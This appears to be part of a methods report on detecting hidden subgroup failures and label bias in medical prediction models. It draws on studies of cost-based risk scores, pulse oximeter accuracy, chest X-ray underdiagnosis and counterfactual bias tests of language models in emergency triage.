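Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay scores from 1 to 4, with five yes-or-no traits, one of which affected the errors. The table shows how often FairTree raised a false alarm when no trait mattered, and how often it detected an average difference of 0.2 points between two groups of equal size. It also shows how often SliceLine raised false alarms with α set to 0.90.

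| People tested | FairTree false alarms | FairTree detects the difference | SliceLine false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 11% | 94% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 43% | 76% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 94% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 100% | 3% |

These results are for FairTree's running-total test. A slower version that shuffles the data detected the same difference in only 17 percent of runs with 1,000 people. Differences were harder to detect in small groups. With 500 people in all and a difference of 0.25 points, the running-total test detected the difference 91 percent of the time when the affected group had 100 members and 32 percent when it had 50.

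The settings used make the comparison with SliceLine less decisive than it looks. Debelak allowed slices as small as 10 people, while SliceLine's usual minimum is at least 32, and smaller slices produce more false alarms. With α at 0.60, SliceLine detected nothing, but at that setting a slice containing half the population needs about 1.7 times the average error to score above zero, far more than these simulations produced.

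Neher and Wolfson ran 500 simulations for each condition. With 1,000 patients and no real differences, the unfairness tree split falsely in 4.8 percent of runs. When the worst-affected group's scores were inflated enough to turn a true risk of 20 percent into 29 percent, the tree split in 94 percent of runs, but it identified the responsible combination of traits in only 29 percent. With half that distortion, it split in 36 percent. They simulated only the calibration version, so the false alarm rate of a tree built to detect differences in missed cases is unknown.

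Debelak trained a model to predict income from real census records, then planted two faults in its predictions for about 9,000 people: a constant error for those under 25 and random noise for those working more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree found both faults and ignored a shuffled trait that should not have mattered. The version using the running-total test wrongly labelled each fault as a mixture of bias and variance, while the slower version labelled both correctly. After Debelak grouped ages into decades, FairTree put the age boundary at 35 instead of 25, and SliceLine missed the planted faults and reported men as a subgroup instead.

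Neher and Wolfson tested six models that predicted death within 30 days, using data from a heart attack trial in the early 1990s. They analysed the 30,510 of its 41,021 patients who received streptokinase or tPA, two clot-dissolving drugs. The models looked similar overall, ranking a patient who died as higher risk than a survivor 78 to 82 percent of the time. But the tree found 5,013 patients whose risk one model substantially underestimated. They were outside the United States, had waited more than an hour for relief from chest pain and had no previous cardiovascular disease, a combination that no standard list of demographic groups would include.

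### Confirming a discovery on fresh data

The worst subgroup in a large search usually looks worse than it is. Suppose a model's true miss rate is 10 percent in all 1,024 subgroups, and each subgroup contains 100 real cases. By chance alone, the worst subgroup will show a miss rate of around 20 percent. On new patients, its rate would probably fall back to about 10 percent.

Testers should therefore set some data aside before the search, write down the few subgroups they find, and test only those on the reserved data. Neher and Wolfson built their models on 20 percent of the patients, searched another 60 percent, and used the remaining 20 percent to check the subgroups they found. Many of the differences reappeared, and the results were more stable when they ignored subgroups with fewer than 50 patients. Searches that skip significance tests can report much smaller subgroups. In one such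 run on census data, SliceFinder's tree-based version reported subgroups of seven and five people.

Confirming that a model does worse on a subgroup can take a lot of data. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 15 percent in the subgroup from 5 percent among everyone else, testers need about 100 patients in the subgroup who have the disease. If the subgroup makes up 2 percent of patients and a tenth of them have the disease, testers need a fresh sample of 50,000 patients. Data from another hospital would provide a stronger check than reserved data from the same hospital, which reflect the same equipment and practices. Subbaswamy and colleagues had data only from hospitals in one network, so they could not make that check.

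### When the trait is not the cause

A subgroup can be confirmed and still suggest the wrong cause. In one of Debelak's simulations, the scoring model penalised essays on a certain topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree flagged a problem in every run but correctly identified topic in only 66 percent of them. A developer who then adjusted the scores by sex would have left the topic penalty in place.

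*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model performed much better for Black patients than for White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5 percent of the data. The gap shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. A decision tree that split on race would have described the gap accurately, but it would not have shown that the gap partly reflected other differences between the patients.

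No search can split on a trait that is missing from the data. If a hospital does not record which patients need an interpreter, a tree may detect the problem only weakly, through other traits. Suppose the model misses 40 percent of cases among those patients and 10 percent among others. In a district where they make up a quarter of the cases, the miss rate is 17.5 percent, and the tree might flag the district. If they were spread evenly across all the recorded groups, the tree would find nothing. A search also cannot find a subgroup that has no patients in the test data.

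### Images and text

An X-ray file doesn't record whether the patient has a chest drain, but the drain is visible in the image. To find subgroups like this, testers usually convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network so that similar images get similar lists. They then group the embeddings into clusters and compare the model's error rates across them. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the hidden groups in a set of bone X-rays.

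Someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, add the radiologists' reports and the technical records, and look for words that are more common in a cluster of errors than among correct predictions for the same diagnosis. They planted faults in X-ray models and checked the ten images most typical of each cluster. When side-view images were rare in training, 62 percent of those ten had the planted trait if the search used only images, and 74 percent if it used only the text of the reports. The figure rose to 91 percent with only the technical records, which state the view. When the fault came from wrong labels, searching only the technical records gave 36 percent, which was worse than picking from all the errors without clustering.

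*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average embedding for each class of object, so the clusters reflect the surroundings more than the object. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, then describes each cluster in five words.

Embeddings can hide the differences that cause errors, because networks learn to ignore variations such as sharpness. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) instead clusters X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. Performance varied more across these clusters than across random ones of the same size and disease mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation, so testers could identify risky images without being able to say what kinds of patients they came from.

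## When the ground truth is skewed

All the tests described so far score a model against recorded answers. If the records are wrong more often for one group, a model can learn the mistake and still score well in every subgroup, because the test records contain the same mistake. Testing on more records of the same kind won't reveal it.

Records can be wrong because the developer chose a proxy label, because an instrument reads too high on some people's skin, or because doctors overlooked disease more often in some patients.

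### A score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial scoring program at a large academic hospital. The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with their later health and costs.

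The program used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
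| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more illnesses, and their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe. A tester who compared scores with costs would still have found almost no bias.

The reason is that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

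Comparing selection rates would not have exposed the problem either, although Matos and colleagues suggest it might have. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the 97th percentile, so the program selected them at a higher rate than White patients, but still less often than it should have given how ill they were.

To estimate how much more often Black patients would qualify without the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure is an upper benchmark because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no program could know in advance.

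The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
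| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of these labels. Predicting total cost is reasonable if the programme exists to save money, though Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase spending on services such as primary care. The choice of label can nearly double the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help.

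Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

The study found that the software ranked Black patients too low for their level of illness, which reduced their share of places in the programmes. It does not show that anyone deteriorated or died for lack of a place. The researchers calculate that the gap in blood sugar control corresponds to a 30 percent difference in mortality, and the gap in blood pressure to 7.6 percent, but they took those relationships from other studies and did not count deaths. If the programmes work as well as health systems believe, some patients were probably harmed, but nobody has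 measured how many.

### Oxygen readings that are too high

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. It estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, from how much of each light the blood absorbs. Skin pigment can distort the estimate. The device itself need not use machine learning, but its readings feed alarms and models that do. AHRQ's *Racial bias in pulse oximetry measurement*, a note from the US agency for healthcare quality, lists decisions that depend on these readings, including whom to treat first, when to start or adjust oxygen, and how to monitor COVID-19 patients at home.

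Drawing blood from an artery gives a more accurate measurement than a pulse oximeter. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in hospital patients receiving extra oxygen, as HealthDay's *Pulse Oximeter Readings May Be Inaccurate in Black Patients* (2021) reported. At the University of Michigan, they had 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients. Among pairs in which the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92 to 96 percent, the true saturation was dangerously low (below 88 percent) in 11.7 percent of those from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients.

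A second cohort, with 37,308 pairs from several hospitals, showed a similar gap. JournalFeed's *Are Pulse Oximeters Inaccurate in Black Patients?* reports 17.0 percent for Black patients (confidence interval 12.2 to 23.3) and 6.2 percent for White patients (5.4 to 7.1).

Later studies found the same problem in other kinds of patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of measurements and found low oxygen that the oximeter missed in 9.6 percent of cases for Black children and 5.8 percent for White children. The oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 4.3 percentage points for Black children and 3.5 for White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found a racial gap on the general wards of American veterans' hospitals, where patients are less ill than in intensive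 care. It also mentions a study that found no significant difference in accuracy by race but included only 19 Black patients.

Suppose a ward alarm sounds when the oximeter reading falls below 90 percent. At the Michigan rates, among 1,000 readings of 92 to 96 percent in each group, the alarm would miss dangerously low oxygen in 117 cases for Black patients and 36 for White patients. If a developer also used the oximeter to define the label, training a model to predict readings below 88 percent, all 153 cases would count as healthy. A tester who used the same records would find no misses among these cases and no disparity between the groups.

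A wrong oxygen reading can lead directly to delayed care. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, describes a Black patient with a reading of 92 percent whom a hospital might send home although the true level is much lower. Readings also help determine who gets oxygen at home, since patients with diseases such as emphysema can qualify if their saturation is below 88 percent. A patient whose true saturation is 86 percent may not qualify if the oximeter reads 4 points too high and shows 90 percent. Sjoding raised this concern in Medical Xpress' *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk* (2020), but was extrapolating from hospital patients to outpatients.

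The measurement error is well documented. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* also cites some evidence of delayed care, in studies that link the error to delays in COVID-19 treatment and in giving oxygen. The evidence on injury is weaker. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes an intensive-care study of 26,603 patients by Henry and colleagues. In that study, low oxygen that the oximeter missed was more common in Black patients than in White patients (6.2 percent versus 3.6 percent) and was associated with higher mortality.

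The association with death could have a cause other than the oximeter's bias, so those two findings together don't establish that the bias kills Black patients. Poor circulation makes oximeters less accurate, for example, and the sickest patients often have poor circulation. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that most studies first count cases of hidden low oxygen and then separately model its association with outcomes. It found insufficient evidence for firm conclusions about unequal clinical harm, but suggestive evidence that Black patients with hidden low oxygen get worse treatment than White patients with the same problem.

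### Chest X-rays with borrowed diagnoses

The recorded answer for a chest X-ray is usually another person's judgment. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on public collections from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). The networks learned to recognise various diseases and to label an image "no finding" when they detected none.

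The researchers defined underdiagnosis as giving "no finding" to a patient whose record listed a disease, so the underdiagnosis rate is a miss rate across all the recorded diseases. They trained each network five times from different random starting points, averaged the results, and used the same threshold for every group.

In the Boston data, the miss rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women compared with White women. The groups with higher miss rates had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the networks were therefore selectively labeling these patients as healthy, rather than just being less accurate for them.

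That pattern can also arise when one group is healthier than another. Take 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients, in an invented example:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, cleared by the model | 40 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Healthy patients cleared | 860 | 400 |
| Share of cleared patients who have disease | 4.4% | 20% |

The miss rate is twice as high for the younger patients, yet a younger patient whom the model clears is much less likely to be ill than an older one. Similarly, among patients the networks cleared in the real data, disease was less common in women than in men and in younger patients than in older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reply that equal miss rates are still desirable, because a sick person whom the model clears is at a disadvantage however rare the disease is in their group. This argument is strong for a triage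 tool, but weaker as evidence that the model has learned something false about the group.

The labels themselves may have been wrong. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and nobody looked at the images again. The researchers counted a disease as absent if the report called it uncertain or did not mention it. Nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that radiologists may have underdiagnosed the same groups.

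Diagnoses that the radiologists missed could make the measured miss rate too low, as in the earlier triage example, and mistakes by the software could make it too high. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease and radiologists recorded it in all of them, but the software wrongly labels 20 healthy patients as having it too. If the model clears 20 of the sick patients and, correctly, 18 of the 20 healthy ones, the measured miss rate is 38 out of 120, or 32 percent, but the true rate is 20 percent. The published gaps could therefore be too small or too large.

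The pattern also changed between hospitals. In the NIH data, the networks missed disease more often in men than in women, and most often in patients over 80, although that age group was tiny. The NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying, and its images came with different labels. A developer who lowered the threshold for detecting disease in women to close the gap in Boston would have widened it at the NIH. Any such correction therefore needs to be tested again at each hospital that adopts it, with labels the hospital has reason to trust.

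Newer models also have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used the Boston collection to test a model trained on both images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

Both studies used stored images, so no patient waited longer because of a model's output. The harm is inferred from how triage would work. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a sick patient whose X-ray the model labeled "no finding" would go to the back of the queue.

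### How to test for label bias

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost score because they had a second set of facts about the same patients. Other testers can adapt their procedure:

1. Name the quantity that matters for the decision. For the care-management programme it was illness, not cost.
2. Find a measure of that quantity that does not share the label's likely errors. It might be a laboratory result, a more accurate instrument or, as in some tests of emergency triage, what later happened to the patient.
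3. Take people from each group with equal scores, and compare them on this measure.
4. Compare the same people on the original label. If the groups match on the label and differ on the independent measure, the label is probably at fault.
5. Retrain the model on a better label and repeat the comparison.

In symbols, a score *R* passes the third step if the average of the independent measure *H* is the same in both groups at every score:

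E[*H* | *R*, group A] = E[*H* | *R*, group B]

This is calibration within groups, measured against the quantity that matters instead of the label. Sjoding and colleagues' study has the same form, with the oximeter reading as the score and the arterial blood sample as the independent measure.

In an invented example, a hospital offers home visits to people with heart failure. Its model predicts who will be admitted to hospital within a year, and everyone with a score of 0.4 gets a visit. Every seriously ill person in group A gets admitted, but only half of those in group B do, because many live far away or can't leave work. To check the model, nurses visit a random sample of people at each score and measure how ill they are.

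| Score | People in each group | Admitted (both groups) | Seriously ill, group A | Seriously ill, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The model shows no disparity between the two groups when scored against admissions. It misses 150 of the 190 admissions in each group, a miss rate of 79 percent. Both groups also have a false positive rate of 7.4 percent and a positive predictive value of 40 percent.

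At equal scores, however, people in group B are twice as likely as people in group A to be seriously ill. Group B patients with a score of 0.3 get no visits, even though they are more likely to be seriously ill than the group A patients who get them. If the hospital moved 50 visits from group A to these patients, those visits would reach 30 seriously ill people instead of 20.

A tester who replaced the label but still compared only miss rates would not have found the bias. Group B has 380 seriously ill people, and the model misses 300 of them, which is again 79 percent. The model's predictive value for serious illness is 80 percent in group B and 40 percent in group A, so the tester might even conclude that it favours group B. Comparing the groups at equal scores shows that group B's scores are too low.

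The nurses could visit a sample instead of everyone, as long as it included people with low scores. At a score of 0.3, they would need about 40 people from each group to tell a rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent, by the usual formula for 80 percent power. At a score of 0.1, where the difference is smaller, they would need about 200 from each group.

Retraining on serious illness may not remove the whole gap. If none of the model's inputs distinguish the two groups, the retrained model will give everyone who now scores 0.3 the average risk of 45 percent, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. The developer would need another input, such as distance from the hospital. A gap at equal scores can therefore come from missing information as well as from a bad label, which is why the fourth step matters. Telling these causes apart also requires assumptions about why the groups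 differ.

The independent measure can be skewed too. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses from medical records, and a person who seldom sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. If this was more common among Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the one they measured. Blood tests and blood pressure depend less on a doctor's judgment, and they showed the same pattern, which is reassuring. To check chest X-rays, a hospital could give a random sample of patients CT scans, which show the lungs in more detail. That would expose some healthy people to extra radiation, so an ethics committee might reasonably prefer to have several radiologists reread the X-rays, even though they could all miss the same things.

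The same test would be useful outside medicine, where proxy labels are also common. Obermeyer and colleagues give the example of policing models that predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. An independent measure is much harder to find in policing than in a hospital.

### What has changed since

The company behind the care-management score repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with one that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They tested this change only on stored data, and as of 2019 they hoped to put the improvements into use but had not yet done so. In KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still)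 Biased?* (June 2026), Obermeyer discussed how far the health care industry had come since the study.

Oximeter testing has changed slowly. Researchers first reported problems in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA issued guidance in 2013 and a warning about accuracy in 2021. In January 2025 it published a stricter draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which would replace the 2013 guidance.

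The draft recommends that manufacturers assess skin tone both by having an observer match the skin to a colour chart, such as the Monk Skin Tone Scale, and by calculating the individual typology angle from an instrument's measurement of skin colour (Healio, 2025). These methods are better than using race, which is only a rough guide to pigment. If a device performs comparably across skin tones, its manufacturer could state this on the label. The FDA also asked manufacturers to recheck oximeters already on the market and planned to publish a list of those that pass, according to MedTech Dive. But the draft does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, including many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

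None of this is binding. Lipnick and colleagues called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences without refinement, according to Medical Brief. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a second-tier priority for the coming year.

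Some manufacturers have acted before the final guidance. Medtronic has won FDA clearance for an oximeter system that it says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Philips won clearance for a new sensor in July 2026, with a typical error of 1.6 percentage points "across diverse skin tones", according to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. That figure is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error. Like any average, it can hide larger errors in a subgroup. For example, the overall figure would still be 1.6 if the sensor's typical error were 1.3 points for four-fifths of the people tested and 2.5 points for the fifth with the darkest skin.

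## Changing one detail: tests of language models in emergency triage

Hospitals are starting to try out large language models, the models behind chatbots, as aids to emergency triage. These models have learned to answer questions by training on vast amounts of text. A nurse can give one a short description of a patient and ask how urgently the patient needs a doctor.

Researchers often check language models for bias in emergency triage with counterfactual tests, which change one detail in a patient's case and compare the model's answers. The tests don't require records of how ill patients were, so researchers can use them even when those records are skewed or rely on a proxy label. But when the answers differ, the tests can't show which one was right.

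### Pairs, repeats and directions

To run a counterfactual test, researchers:

1. Write two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as "59-year-old female" and "59-year-old male". The symptoms, vital signs and medicines stay the same. They leave out cases in which the change makes no medical sense, such as pregnancy.
2. Give each version to the model separately, and more than once. They also compare repeated answers to the same version, to see how often the answer changes by itself.
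3. Count the pairs in which the answers differ, and note which version got the more urgent answer.

The repeats matter because a language model's output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is, but the same input can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero.

Suppose a model answers only "urgent" or "not urgent". It calls the man's version urgent with probability *p*<sub>M</sub> and the woman's with probability *p*<sub>W</sub>, and the two answers are independent. Pairs then flip in each direction at these rates:

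woman rated less urgent = *p*<sub>M</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>W</sub>)

man rated less urgent = *p*<sub>W</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>M</sub>)

The flip rate is the sum of the two. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *p*<sub>M</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>, the net tilt against women. Here are three invented models:

| | *p*<sub>M</sub> | *p*<sub>W</sub> | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Flip rate | Net tilt against women |
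|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic and balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 points |
| Erratic and tilted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| Steady and tilted | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10 points |

The erratic, balanced model changes its answer in half of all pairs without favouring either sex. It is too unreliable for a hospital to use, because it could by chance send a dying patient to the back of the queue, but this is equally likely to happen to men and women. The steady model has a much lower flip rate, but every flip goes against a woman.

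Researchers often report direction as a ratio, but random flips can distort it. The two tilted models disadvantage women by the same 10 points, yet the erratic one has a ratio of only 1.5 to 1 because its random flips add to both numbers. Testers should report the difference as well. They also need enough flips to judge direction. With 100 flips, a balanced model would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about 6 percent of the time.

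### Swapping the patient's sex

Young and Matthews (2026) ran a large test of this kind on five models in *EQUITRIAGE*. They took 9,346 cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, kept the real complaints, vital signs and medicines, and added invented first names because the records contain none. They also made a copy of each case with the opposite sex and a matching name. The models rated every version on the Emergency Severity Index, which American hospitals use to rank patients from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

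In the table, the middle three columns are calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate, sex swapped | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Net tilt against women | Flip rate, identical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 points | 4.8% |
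| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Two models under-triaged women. DeepSeek gave the woman's version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as it gave the man's version that level (confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44), and Gemini did so 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.52). GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral showed no clear direction.

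The last column comes from a run in which Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from every case. They intended this as a remedy for bias, but it is also a check on randomness, because it makes the two versions of a pair identical. Nemotron changed its answer in 63.5 percent of identical pairs. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, swapping the patient's sex produced about as many flips as changing nothing, or fewer. (The comparison is rough, since a model may be less steady when it doesn't know the patient's age.)

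Young and Matthews decided in advance that randomness would explain a flip rate of up to 5 percent, and they read every higher rate as sensitivity to gender. They deliberately reran identical text on only one model, Gemini, and its answer changed in 2 of 499 cases. Gemini was the steadiest of the five models, so little can be inferred from this result about how much the others vary by chance. Nemotron's flip rate of 43.8 percent is mainly a sign of unreliability.

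However, randomness cannot explain DeepSeek's tilt, because its flips split evenly when the text was identical, but more than two-thirds went against women when the sex was swapped. Nemotron has a small tilt against men. At 1.8 points, it is about as large as Gemini's tilt against women, but Nemotron's ratio of 0.92 looks close to balanced because its many random flips pull the ratio toward 1.

The disparity between women and men was largest for chest pain, where under-triage could mean a missed heart attack. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man less urgent in 10. For Gemini, the ratio was nearly 5 to 1. Gemini's disparity also grew with age, from a ratio of 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those 65 or over.

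Comparing men and women as groups would probably not have revealed DeepSeek's bias. The shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by 2.4 percentage points, within the 5-point difference that Young and Matthews had set as acceptable. Among patients given the same level, the shares of women and men admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 points.

The researchers also swapped the sex and the name separately to find out which change mattered. With DeepSeek, changing only the sex produced a ratio of 1.57, and changing only the name made almost no difference. With Gemini, neither change alone shifted the answers against women. Each single change flipped about 19 percent of Gemini's answers, more than the 11.7 percent flipped by changing both together. The original cases had gone through one online service and the altered ones through another, which may account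 for some of the extra flips.

Prompt instructions did not reliably reduce the models' bias. Telling GPT-4.1-Nano to ignore demographics raised its flip rate from 9.9 to 38.1 percent and gave it a net tilt of about 4 points against men. Asking DeepSeek to reason step by step raised its flip rate to 57.5 percent and roughly doubled its net tilt against women, to 8.6 points, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35.

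Removing the patient's sex prevents a model from reacting to that word. But the researchers also removed age, which a triage nurse needs to know, and agreement with the recorded levels fell in all five models. Other details may also stand in for the missing ones. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 patient details, each worded both positively and negatively. Young and Matthews cite the work as evidence that such details can trigger bias after demographic words are removed.

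### Race, income and housing

The largest test of demographic labels began as a smaller study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024). They used a language model to write 500 emergency cases and had two doctors check 200 of them. They then made 24 versions of each case, one without demographic details and 23 with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine other models answered four questions about every version, giving 432,000 answers in total. According to Young and Matthews, the version published in 2025 had 1,000 cases (half of them real), 32 variations and 1.7 million outputs.

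Triage changed the least of the four decisions in the 2024 results. Across all nine models, patients labelled Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender were slightly more likely to be rated urgent, by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences when analysed individually, and because there were 23 groups per model, a few such results could be due to chance.

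Recommendations for mental health assessments changed most. GPT-4o, for example, recommended one far more often when the patient was labelled unhoused, even though the medical facts were the same. If doctors followed such advice, they might look for a psychiatric explanation first and find a physical illness late. The models also recommended more scans for patients labelled high-income and fewer tests for those labelled low-income.

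Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested sex and race together in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. They found that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning when data were missing or unlike the training data. According to Young and Matthews, an earlier version of the study found demographic preferences that appeared only in particular clinical situations, so an average over all cases could hide them.

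### Scoring the choice by who got worse

None of these results shows whether a changed answer was a mistake. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) addressed this by comparing models' choices with what later happened to real patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), from their university, UT Southwestern, describes the method. They paired patients from Stanford and the same Boston hospital who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, and asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first. With only neutral clinical information, all three models chose correctly at rates well above chance. The researchers then added details to the records and checked whether the models' choices changed.

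Each pair had one patient who later deteriorated and one who did not, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). When an added detail flipped a model's choice away from the patient who deteriorated, the flip was therefore harmful, at least in theory. The tests covered 221,556 comparisons and 18 kinds of added detail. Labeling a patient a frequent visitor caused harmful flips in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5 percent. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

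The "up to" figures are the worst results among several combinations of model and hospital, and the models varied a lot. Choosing between two patients is also simpler than ranking a full waiting room.

Alexander reports that stigmatizing phrases also caused more harmful flips than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the paired phrases differ in clinical content as well as tone. UT Southwestern gives the example of "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day is in a different medical state from someone on stable treatment, and a triage model should take that into account. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of stigma from the effect of new clinical facts.

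### One sentence in the notes

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of wording more cleanly, though it concerns treatment rather than triage. Clinical experts wrote one neutral case for each of four stigmatized conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases with versions that cast doubt on the patient, blamed the patient or used degrading language, and kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same. For instance, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version "is insisting" on it in the other.

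Nine models chose among four treatments for each patient. The researchers scored the least intensive treatment 0, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most comprehensive 100. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. One such sentence was enough to shift the choices, and more shifted them further. Phrases expressing doubt had the largest effect on treatment.

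Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, sex and race, producing 128 versions of each text. The wording of the notes affected the models' choices much more than any of these traits. But if doctors write doubtful notes more often about Black patients, even a model that ignores race will recommend less care for them, and swapping "Black" for "White" will not reveal this disparity.

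One weakness of the study is that it covered only four medical situations. The 128 versions produced more answers without adding situations. The scoring also treated more care as better. For sickle cell pain, the top score went to the largest dose of a strong opioid, which is not always the right choice. The results clearly show that wording changes what these models recommend, but they do not show how often the change would hurt a patient.

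Asking the models to reason longer reduced the effect without removing it. Having a model first rewrite the notes in neutral language worked less well, apparently because the models were poor at spotting the phrases that influenced them.

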